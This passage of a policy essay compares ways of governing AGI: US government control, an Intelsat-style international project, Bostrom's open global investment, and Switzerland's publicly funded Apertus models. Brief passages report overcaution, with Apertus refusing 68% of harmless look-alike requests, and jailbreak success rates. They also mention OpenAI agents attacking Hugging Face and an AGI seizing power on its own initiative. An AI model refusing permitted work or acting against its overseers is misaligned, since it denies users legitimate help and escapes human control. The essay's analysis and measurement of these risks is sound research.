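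The board is the only one of the seven safeguards that could overrule the project's managers, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it that authority. Its members would still need protection from the President, who could otherwise replace anyone who voted to stop. The Federal Trade Commission's experience in 2025 suggests that a law limiting the grounds for dismissal may not be enough. If the project were classified, the public might never learn that the board had objected.

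### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Predicting how the government would use its own AGI involves some guesswork, but in 2026 it showed how it treats a supplier that tries to restrict it. The Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in July 2025, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic, which allowed most military uses, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without a human in control.

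In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to change its terms. If it refused, he would end its contract and either use the Defense Production Act to force the change or declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon applied the supply chain label, which the government normally reserves for companies connected to foreign adversaries. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* says that it was never clear how the Act could have applied, but that the threat alone made people ask how much control the government could exert over a laboratory.

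Anthropic said that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. It argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Officials can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The company noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

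The Pentagon replied that it had no wish to carry out illegal surveillance or to let weapons operate without human judgment. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Commanders need to know that a tool will work when they need it, and unlike Anthropic, they answer to an elected government. This explains why the Pentagon might buy from someone else, but not why the government tried to drive other customers away from Anthropic too.

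Anthropic sued. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked both Trump's order and the Pentagon's label. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, based on a different law. The judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its technology during a conflict than to one company's financial losses. Anthropic could therefore work with civilian agencies again but not with the Pentagon. Neither preliminary ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

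Anthropic could resist because it was a separate company with other customers, the freedom to explain its reasons publicly, and its own rights to defend in court. The director of a government AGI project who objected to the same uses could resign or appeal to Congress, but could hardly sue to keep control of the system. Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would bind a public project as well as a private supplier, and would not depend on a company's willingness to lose a contract.

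### Temporary limits on new models

The government also limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which shows that it can restrain a developer without owning it. But the limit on Mythos applied only to foreigners, and Americans could misuse a model too. The limit was better suited to protecting a national advantage than the public from an unsafe system.

The administration was less willing to create permanent rules. It drafted an order under which the National Security Agency would have run classified tests on frontier models, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily. The draft said that nothing in it was mandatory. Trump cancelled the signing when some executives were already on their way to Washington, and told reporters he did not want to undermine America's lead over China.

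The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation went ahead with testing anyway, and had completed 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by the time the White House was considering checks before release, X-Risk Daily reports. Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump, and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to Biden, called on Congress to require outside audits of developers' safety claims. Analysts at the Cato Institute warned that requiring prior approval could become a "kill switch" for innovation. They have reason to worry that officials could block a company's product for political reasons, especially after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

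In a single government project, the people who build the system and the people who judge it would all work for the President, whereas an audit law would keep the two groups separate. If the system failed a safety test, the President would have to choose between delaying it and keeping the lead over China, and no other American developer could show that a safer system was possible.

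## An international AGI project or shareholders worldwide

About 4% of the world's people are American, so even a perfectly democratic AGI project run by the United States government would leave almost everyone else without a vote. Several governments could instead build AGI together, or companies could keep building it and sell voting shares to buyers anywhere in the world.

### The CERN model

Supporters of a joint project often call it a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European particle physics organisation that built the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its council. CERN must publish its results and may not do military work.

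According to Belfield, physics experiments outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, as frontier AI is doing now. CERN's members decided on each new machine separately, so nobody had to commit to the Large Hadron Collider at the start. But CERN spends little more than a billion Swiss francs a year, about as much as Amazon's capital spending in two days. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering a CERN-like AI programme of €100 billion over five to seven years, which is about half of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026.

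The bigger difference between CERN and an AGI project is secrecy. CERN can employ physicists from rival countries because it has little that a spy would want. If an AGI project worked as openly, spies could steal the model's weights before anyone had made the system safe. The CERN model is therefore better suited to safety research, which scientists could publish, than to building AGI.

### How Intelsat worked

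Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, was a business that governments set up by treaty. Its members invested money, paid to use the satellites and earned a return. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a precedent because AGI, like satellites, will probably be strategically important but have mainly commercial uses.

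In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in the space race but led in communications satellites, and could have built a global satellite system alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company with some directors chosen by the President. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement that set up Intelsat. Comsat managed the system and bought satellites from competing firms. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the globe in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

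The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gave each member votes equal to its quota, the percentage of the costs it paid, which depended on its likely use of the system. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room.

Forethought says the American share of Intelsat was 60.1% at the start and could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because making room for new members would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%. The usual starting figure in histories of Intelsat is 61%, which would have fallen to 50.6%. Western Europe had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%.

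The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member, the United States, held. No group could reach that total without the United States, so it had a veto, but it also needed allies. If every European member opposed a satellite it wanted, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 69.5 of the 73.5 points needed. After 60 days of deadlock, the requirement for some decisions, including this one, fell to 69.5 points, so the Europeans could delay the satellite but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

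### How the votes changed and Intelsat ended

The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system and because the United States promised to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technological lead to have shrunk. The permanent agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of votes at 40%, however much the country used the system, and Comsat handed over management by 1979. Every member country also had one vote in a new assembly, but a board with weighted votes ran the business.

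Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for more than a decade, then lost business to national satellites, regional systems and, in the 1990s, fibre-optic cables. President Reagan decided in 1984 that the United States should allow more competition, and Intelsat's new competitors complained that its status as a treaty organisation gave it unfair advantages. Many of its owners had begun as state telephone monopolies, but by about 2000 most of Intelsat belonged to companies that were wholly or partly private or planned to be, according to a U.S. Senate report.

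Intelsat transferred its assets to a private company on 18 July 2001, and its members received shares in that company, according to the U.S. Code. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and SES, a competitor based in Luxembourg, bought it in 2025.

Intelsat's history is good evidence that a country with a commanding lead will sometimes share control, and can do so quickly, since only two years passed between the American law and the interim agreement. But the United States agreed that it would later give up power because it expected its lead to shrink. A country that expected AGI to increase its lead would have much less reason to make that promise or to keep it. The armed forces also built their own satellites, so they didn't need permission from Intelsat's members. AGI would matter far more to the military than Intelsat did.

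### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a detailed plan based on the precedent. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt.

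| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries that follow the project's rules | 10% | Not clearly stated |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that invest | 23% | Countries only |

The plan would split half of the 10% equally between countries and the other half by population. India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1% of the project unless it bought more. The author admits that the plan is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks the United States would refuse anything much less favourable to itself.

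The United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The second condition matters more because, if companies bought the whole 23%, which would carry no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and would not need an ally to reach two-thirds. Yet the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires only two-thirds of the votes for these decisions.

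The plan also gives the allies physical means of enforcement, which Intelsat's members never had. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut all of them down. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide the key into nine pieces, so that any six founders, but no fewer, could unlock them. This would stop the United States from taking the finished system for itself, at least until someone copied the weights while they were in use. The author concedes that the United States might plausibly reject the shutdown switches, and mentions a milder version where each country could destroy only its own chips.

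Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations outside the project unless the project approved them. Countries that stayed out but obeyed the limit would receive some equity, limited access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would bar countries that broke the limit from all AI-related trade. China could join but not as a founder, and the plan excludes Taiwan from the founders to make China more likely to join.

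A reader of the forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that a project with many members might be unable to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone could rule the idea out. A small group of founders and the divided key would help, but every additional country brings more staff whom a foreign agency could recruit.

The United States would gain money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold the chips and the machines that make them. That threat is strongest before the data centres are full, so the allies would need their safeguards in place early. The author tentatively thinks the project is desirable but has become more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI do what its developers intend.

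### Why the first project might govern the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a further reason to involve several countries. The people who govern the first AGI project will decide whose instructions the system follows. If the AGI then helps build much more capable systems quickly, the project might automate most of the economy or disarm every army before anyone could stop it. Its board would in effect be a world government, although nobody had chosen it for that role.

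Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely host to reach this position, because its own government could monitor it and take control. Forethought still prefers a government-led project, because it expects the state to step in anyway, and a hasty takeover would probably exclude other countries. It favours a coalition of democracies in which each member could resist another that was becoming authoritarian. The arrangement would be temporary, so that people could design something better with AGI's help.

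Each country's number of votes would also be fixed. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating citizens very quickly, perhaps digital ones. But fixed votes would become unfair to any country whose population grew for ordinary reasons.

Forethought's case for leaving most countries out is weaker. Forethought says that moving from a dictator to a coalition of 100 million people increases the number represented by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions of people to the whole world adds only about one more. Counting this way makes the exclusion of billions of people seem negligible. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. All of these recommendations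 depend on AGI giving its owner an overwhelming advantage, and Forethought does not claim that they are right all things considered.

### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield takes the F-35 fighter as his model for an allied project. The American company Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft with subcontractors from several allied countries, and each ally's access to the technology depends partly on how much it pays. The programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

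Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot, in which governments order the next generation of chips together and train one frontier model. If this went well, they would build larger data centres, gradually absorb the private projects, and might eventually negotiate limits with China. Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely American one on seven properties. By his own judgement, it ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race, second to the American project on security, and last on feasibility.

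Allies would have less formal power in Belfield's plan than in Forethought's. Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions after informing or consulting them, because it would not accept being outvoted. Allies could object or leave. He also wants the computers to be in the United States, so an ally that left would take its money and future chip deliveries but not the model.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) gives Britain's experience with the atomic bomb as a warning. In agreements made in 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill committed their countries to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war. But Congress cut Britain off in 1946, once the bomb existed, and Britain had to develop its own at great expense.

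### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes leaving AGI with companies but encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy their shares. He calls this open global investment and describes it as an improved version of the present situation. It could involve one company or several. He offers it as an option to compare with others and says he is not strongly convinced of it.

In Bostrom's example of a single American company, Class A shares carry one vote, Class B ten and Class C 1,000, and all three earn profits. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. Citizens of countries that agreed to a framework for responsible AI could also buy Class B and Class C, and some Class C shares could go to the founders. Rival powers such as China would be welcome to invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that profits and votes should ideally be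 spread widely.

The host government would set safety standards, and could block a product, stop the development of more advanced models or vet staff to prevent spying. It could also subsidise the company, buy its shares or hold back its competitors. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, force foreigners to sell or impose special punitive taxes, which would rule out the Sanders bill's 50% tax. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate AI products at home and, as a last resort, seize data centres on their own territory.

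Bostrom has three motives. He thinks established property law would be more reliable than an institution invented for AGI. He wants powerful people in many countries to own shares, so that they have a personal reason to defend the company and foreign rivals have less reason to attack it or race against it. He also thinks the model could be adopted soon, because existing companies and investors would accept it and governments would not have to fund it.

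Sharing the profits would probably reduce enmity in the race model's sense, because a country loses less if it owns shares in the winner. But shares would not protect China from an American army equipped with AGI. Bostrom accepts that foreign rivals would not abandon their own projects under present conditions, and claims only that they might pursue them less urgently.

### Comparing inequality

Bostrom argues that his model would be less unequal than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and approaches 1 when one person owns everything. To calculate it, an economist lines up the world's people from the smallest owner to the largest and draws a curve of the share that they own together as each person is added. If B is the area under that curve, the coefficient is:

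G = 1 − 2B.

If only Americans owned the project, in equal shares, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B is 0.021 and G is 0.958. Bostrom estimates that G for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. No standard database covers this, so he starts from the figure for all wealth, 0.889, and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth.

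The same calculation applies to an allied project. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have about 9.4% of the world's people. If all those people owned the project equally, the coefficient would be 0.91, no worse than Bostrom's estimate for shares.

The comparison also depends on the measure. If Americans owned the project equally, no 1% of the world's people could own more than 24% of it. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably more than half of its shares. Open investment would therefore spread ownership over more countries, but it would give the richest 1% about twice the stake that any 1% could have in an equally owned American project.

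Bostrom replies in advance that American ownership would not be equal in practice, and that taxes on the company and its shareholders would pay for public services in many countries. Both points are fair, although much of the corporate tax would go to the United States.

### Whether a share gives real influence

Bostrom's coefficient describes ownership, but votes can be far more concentrated. If 90% of the shares were Class A with one vote each, 9% were Class B with ten votes each and 1% were Class C with 1,000 votes each, the Class A shareholders would receive 90% of the profits but have less than 8% of the votes, while the Class C shareholders would have 85%.

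If a handful of people hold a fraction f of the votes, and the rest are distributed with a coefficient g, the coefficient for all votes is approximately:

G = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − g).

If g is 0.91, the imagined company has a coefficient of 0.99. Anthropic, whose seven founders control 50.1% of the vote on general matters, has a coefficient of about 0.96, the same as an American project that Bostrom considers less fair. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought the industry closer to his model by letting foreigners and small savers buy shares, but it gave them no power to elect a director.

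Many shareholders do not vote their shares either. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage investments for millions of savers, together control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives. Voters choose a representative mainly for how he or she will vote. Savers can move to another fund, but few choose a pension fund for how it votes.

People with no savings would have no shares. Bostrom answers that they would probably have even less influence over a purely American project or a privately held company, and that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them. At Anthropic's offer price, 1% of the company would have cost about $11 billion, roughly what the economy of Malawi produces in a year. A charity or a rich government could buy a stake for Malawians, but the donor would choose how to vote unless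 it set up a way to ask them.

### Promises not to seize

A government that hosted the first AGI would be strongly tempted to take it, and Bostrom suggests several ways to make that harder. A company could hold patents and other intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries, and keep data centres and copies of its weights abroad. Each country in a group could also hold a cryptographic key, and the company's American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. If two-thirds of the countries had to object before the computers stopped, no single country could sabotage the company. But every foreign copy of the weights would be another target for thieves.

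Bostrom also relies on American law. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later statute, and the other country then has no remedy in American courts. The constitutional right to compensation for seized property is harder to override, and it protects foreign shareholders too. He acknowledges exceptions, such as the property that Japanese Americans lost when the government interned them during the Second World War.

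Compensation protects shareholders less than it seems to, because the government can still take the company if it pays. Shareholders would then lose their votes when they mattered most. Bostrom himself gives the example of the Black Hills, which the United States seized from the Sioux in the 1870s. The Supreme Court upheld $100 million in compensation in 1980, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

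A foreign government would also know that the safety of its shares depended on good relations with Washington. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell its American business or see the app banned. After these measures, which many Americans supported, China could hardly treat a large holding in an American AGI company as safe. Even if Congress passed a law protecting such holdings, a later Congress could repeal it.

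Shareholders would have the strongest protection if many influential Americans owned the same shares, because those Americans would also lose money if the government seized the shares and paid too little. But the government could compensate its own citizens more generously than foreigners, or leave everyone's shares alone and take over only the company's decisions.

### The forum discussion

The paper appeared in August 2025 on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and AI, where Bostrom answered several critics. One had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid encouraging another AI company. This critic complained that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom replied that the founders and investors had followed the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption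 against confiscating their gains afterwards. He said governments could still tax them, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the rates did not approach 100%.

Another reader argued that the profit motive corrupts companies, as it did in the tobacco industry, and that whoever runs an AGI company could train the system to favour them over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too, so critics need to show that companies are worse. He thought that might depend on the particular people in charge. The reader also pointed out that the model would let governments restrict AI companies severely, but that doing so would remove its appeal to those companies, one of its advertised advantages. Bostrom thought the companies would still prefer it to being nationalised or shut down.

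One reader noted that China's property rights are weaker and that the Communist Party interferes in business. Bostrom said this made a Chinese version less likely but not less desirable. He told someone who wanted no AGI at all that the paper compares ways of developing it and does not cover whether to develop it.

One critic thought the model did little more than let companies do as they liked, and asked what would happen if one of them used its AGI to take over the world. Bostrom answered that either the company or the host government could stop a dangerous system, whereas in a government project only the government could. The host government could also watch the company closely. He conceded that his model has no special safeguard against an AGI that seizes power on its own initiative, a danger he considers common to every proposal.

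His answer about a takeover by a company is hard to reconcile with his protections against seizure. Forethought considers companies less dangerous than governments in this respect because the state can seize a company by force. If foreign data centres, hidden copies of the weights and remote switches prevented the American government from seizing an honest company, they would also make it harder for the government to stop a dishonest one.

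## AI models built with public money

No international AGI project exists yet, but several governments pay for AI models or for the computers that train them. The best documented example is Apertus, a family of language models from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL.

### How Switzerland built Apertus

The team trained Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. It released the first version in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models learned from 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and that about 40% of the data was not in English.

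Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. The Swiss team obeyed these requests, and also applied those in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web. To make it harder for the model to memorize passages word for word, the team's training method skipped some tokens when calculating the model's errors. This largely prevented the model from reciting texts, even those that appeared 128 times in its training data.

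Version 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026. The team trained the existing models further instead of starting again, and added the ability to understand images and audio. Version 1.5 was still the latest version in November, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*. The team plans to release version 2.0 in 2027.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports computing use in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). The main training of version 1.5 took about 2 million GPU-hours, and the whole project received 9 million. Renting 9 million GPU-hours at an assumed price of $3 each would cost $27 million, excluding salaries. The largest training run used 2,048 chips at once. For about two weeks, another project needed the whole Alps supercomputer, so the Apertus team could train only at night and on weekends.

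Apertus is much more open than a model that releases only its weights. The team also publishes the training data, the code, the training methods and a charter of the principles it wants the model to follow. Users must accept a use policy before downloading the weights. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an independent assessment of the public summary of the training data, gave the summary 87% for transparency but gave its general information only 48% for clarity.

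### Test results

Xu and colleagues compared the larger Apertus model with others whose weights anyone can download. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 date from 2026, like Apertus 1.5, while Meta's Llama 3.3 dates from 2024. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3.1's training data and methods as well as its weights. The table gives each model's percentage score when it answers without extra reasoning first.

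| Test | Apertus 1.0 | Apertus 1.5 | OLMo 3.1 | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 87.6 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 28.1 | 32.1 | 35.3 | 58.5 | 72.1 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
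| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Apertus improved on every test in the table. But Gemma 4, which has fewer than half as many parameters, scored higher on all of them, including the one about Switzerland.

The distance to closed models is greater. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores about 25%. Schneier and Sanders give OpenAI's results on it as 30% for the model behind the first ChatGPT in November 2022, 36% for GPT-4 five months later and 78% for o1 in 2024. Apertus 1.5 therefore performs on this test like a leading model from more than three years earlier, though the test conditions may have differed. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at its launch, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year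 on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

Openness explains only part of the gap. A developer that publishes its data and respects opt-outs has less to train on, but a public or nonprofit developer can evidently do better than Apertus without keeping its methods secret. When the models could reason before answering, OLMo 3.1 scored 79% on the 2025 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition, and Apertus scored 22%. K2-V2, a fully open model from a university founded by Abu Dhabi's government, is the same size as Apertus and scored 54% on GPQA.

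Apertus does best in languages that companies have little reason to serve. Bilingual volunteers scored translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Switzerland's Romansh language, from 0 to 100 without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model scored 77, compared with 3.5 for EuroLLM, a larger European model, and 0 for a model from the French company Mistral. Apertus also beat both in translations into Bernese German, but scored only 34.

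### How people use it

Ibrahim reports that users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by September 2026, and that its developers knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents. The canton's migration office benefits most, because it can translate personal papers in many languages without sending them to a commercial provider. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version for Southeast Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what was in the training data.

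Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 more useful than the first version, but still too likely to make statements that its sources did not support. Liip has not used Apertus for clients. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). He wants to give organisations a transparent model to build on.

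### The argument for a public option

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders propose something similar on a larger scale for the United States in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023). The federal government would fund and direct the development of models for anyone to use, while companies would continue to make the chips, run the data centres and sell finished products.

The public model would operate alongside private ones rather than replace them. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier (2024) compares it to public roads, the postal service and a public health insurance plan that competes with private insurers. It would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical conduct that companies would have to match or exceed. Public debate could also settle questions that companies now decide alone, such as whether to train on copyrighted work and who gets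 access when demand exceeds computing power.

Suppose a public service summarises a hospital's reports for $1 each and a company charges $3. The hospital will choose the company only if its summaries are worth at least $2 more each. The public service therefore limits what the company can charge, but only for work that the public service does almost as well. Apertus might limit the price of translation between Swiss languages, but it would have little effect on the price of advanced programming, where companies' models can do work that Apertus can't.

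Free models from Meta and Chinese companies already do more than public models to hold prices down, so a public model can contribute more by setting a standard of conduct. Because the Swiss team respected opt-outs and listed its training data, a legislator can ask a company why it does not do the same. The company can answer that this would make its models worse, though nobody yet knows by how much.

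Schneier and Sanders also consider two cheaper alternatives. The government could license private models, but it would not know in detail how companies trained them and could not control the training. It could instead rely on nonprofits, but their donors and leaders may change their minds, as Schneier and Sanders say happened at OpenAI.

### Other public programmes

Most other public programmes provide computing power to many users instead of building one national model.

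| Programme | Public money | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion recommended in 2023; a smaller pilot began in 2024 | About 5,000 H100 chips around 2024 |
| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–2027, including other supercomputing | 19 sites chosen by late 2025; JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 chips |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund announced in 2025 | Up to five sites planned, with about 100,000 chips each |
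| IndiaAI Mission | ₹103.7 billion (about $1.2 billion) over five years | More than 38,000 chips by late 2025 |

The American programme gives researchers time on government and company computers. Europe's AI factories combine supercomputers with help for start-ups and universities. Its planned gigafactories would use public and private money to train very large models. India rents chips to start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices. It gave the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 chips for six months to build an Indian language model.

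IndiaAI's budget averages about $240 million a year. Alphabet plans capital spending of up to $205 billion in 2026, roughly 850 times as much. India's lower wages do little to close this gap because India buys the same chips on the world market.

Europe's gigafactory fund is much larger, but it is only about a ninth of what Alphabet plans to spend in one year. All five gigafactories together would have about 500,000 chips. If each chip is equivalent to two or three H100s, they would have one to two times the computing power that Meta's Prometheus site had in May 2026. Europe could train a competitive model with that much computing power if it devoted most of it to one project and the sites opened before the leading models had moved far ahead. Dividing the sites between countries and users makes this less likely.

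### Falling behind the frontier

If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a model two years behind the best closed model can complete tasks only 1/64 as long. The best open-weight models lag by months, so a government that mainly wants capable AI on its own computers would do better to download one of them than to train its own.

Many public services do not need the best model. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes experiments that ran such services on an institution's own computers, with modest computing power and a modest budget. Schneier and Sanders accept that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but think wider access would be worth it. A weaker model is good enough for translating forms, but it doesn't help a public body that wants a say in how companies build AGI.

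Being behind also makes Apertus safer to publish. When Xu and colleagues tested the smaller model, 1.3% of direct requests for harmful help succeeded, compared with 31.5% of requests that people had written to trick the model. They say the main defence against serious misuse is that the model is not very capable. Before release, they also removed the refusals from test copies and let outside evaluators examine what those copies could do. A public developer that reached the frontier would have to either publish without the protection of low capability or give up some of its openness.

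### Government influence over content

A government that pays for a model may try to decide what the model tells people. China already requires AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Governments can also put pressure on private developers through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what he called woke ideology. Under Schneier's plan, the government would decide how to train and deploy a public model. He sees this as the way to give voters a say, while critics fear giving the government that power.

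Publishing a model's training data, methods and intended values makes political interference easier to detect. It also lets anyone who dislikes the result retrain the model, although most users will never do so or read the charter setting out its values. Universities with secure funding could provide further protection, since ministers would find it harder to give orders to them than to a government department.

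Public developers may also make their models refuse too many requests in order to avoid controversy. On a difficult set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the larger Apertus model refused 3% after its first stage of instruction training and 68% after the final stages. Some of these requests arguably deserved a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final figure.

### Money for the same companies

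Public programmes buy much of what they need from the companies whose power they are meant to balance. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Alps with Nvidia chips, and both companies are American. Nvidia and Microsoft donated computing to the American pilot, which introduced researchers to their products. Schneier and Sanders complained in 2023 that the $2.6 billion recommended for the American resource would mostly benefit large technology companies. Their own proposal has a similar weakness, because it leaves chips and cloud data centres to private companies. A reader of their essay asked whether a cloud company could spy on a public model or manipulate it.

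*Sovereign AI* (2025) describes large American companies as dominant in AI infrastructure, models, data and even the tests used to compare models. The Apertus team also relied on a large company's model in training, using one from Alibaba to criticise the smaller Apertus model's answers so that it would follow the Swiss charter. Letting Apertus criticise its own answers produced better agreement with the charter but lowered its mathematics performance by about 3%, so the team chose Alibaba's model.

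A country that buys its own computer gains some independence. It pays the chipmaker once instead of paying a cloud company every month, and no provider can raise the price or cut off access. But it must still be able to buy the next one. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export rules that would have limited how many advanced chips Switzerland could import. The Trump administration withdrew them in May, before they took effect.

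### Whether a public developer can influence AGI

A team that is two years behind can train people to check the companies that might build AGI, though it cannot decide when AGI arrives or who controls it. EPFL described Apertus at its launch as a way to strengthen AI expertise (EPFL's *Apertus*), and more than a hundred people worked on version 1.5.

Some research on Apertus, a publicly funded model, resembles the work an inspector would need to do. Researchers built a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal numbers, to detect when Apertus was making things up. The same method had worked on a model from Meta, but it failed at first on Apertus because the numbers grew about a hundredfold in the later layers. After corrections, when given one invented and one accurate statement, the probe could pick out the invented one about 90% of the time. People who have seen such a tool fail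 will be better able to question a company's claim that its monitoring works.

Governments can also check companies without training large models of their own, as the British and American AI institutes already do. Apertus therefore helps with this only to the extent that training it makes inspectors better at their work. Experience with a weaker model also has limits, since nothing in the Apertus project resembles the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Inspectors would still need access to the companies' strongest models, which a law could require.

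The people trained by working on Apertus would also have to stay in public service. OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices in Zurich and can pay far more than a university. If most of these people left for such companies, the public would have paid to train the companies' staff.

A public developer could also matter more if today's methods do not lead to AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that public research money should support a wider range of designs than the few that companies now pursue. A small laboratory might find a better method without matching the companies' budgets. Apertus does little to test this possibility, because it uses the same basic design as the commercial models. To influence AGI in this way, a public programme would have to fund approaches that companies neglect and accept that many will fail.
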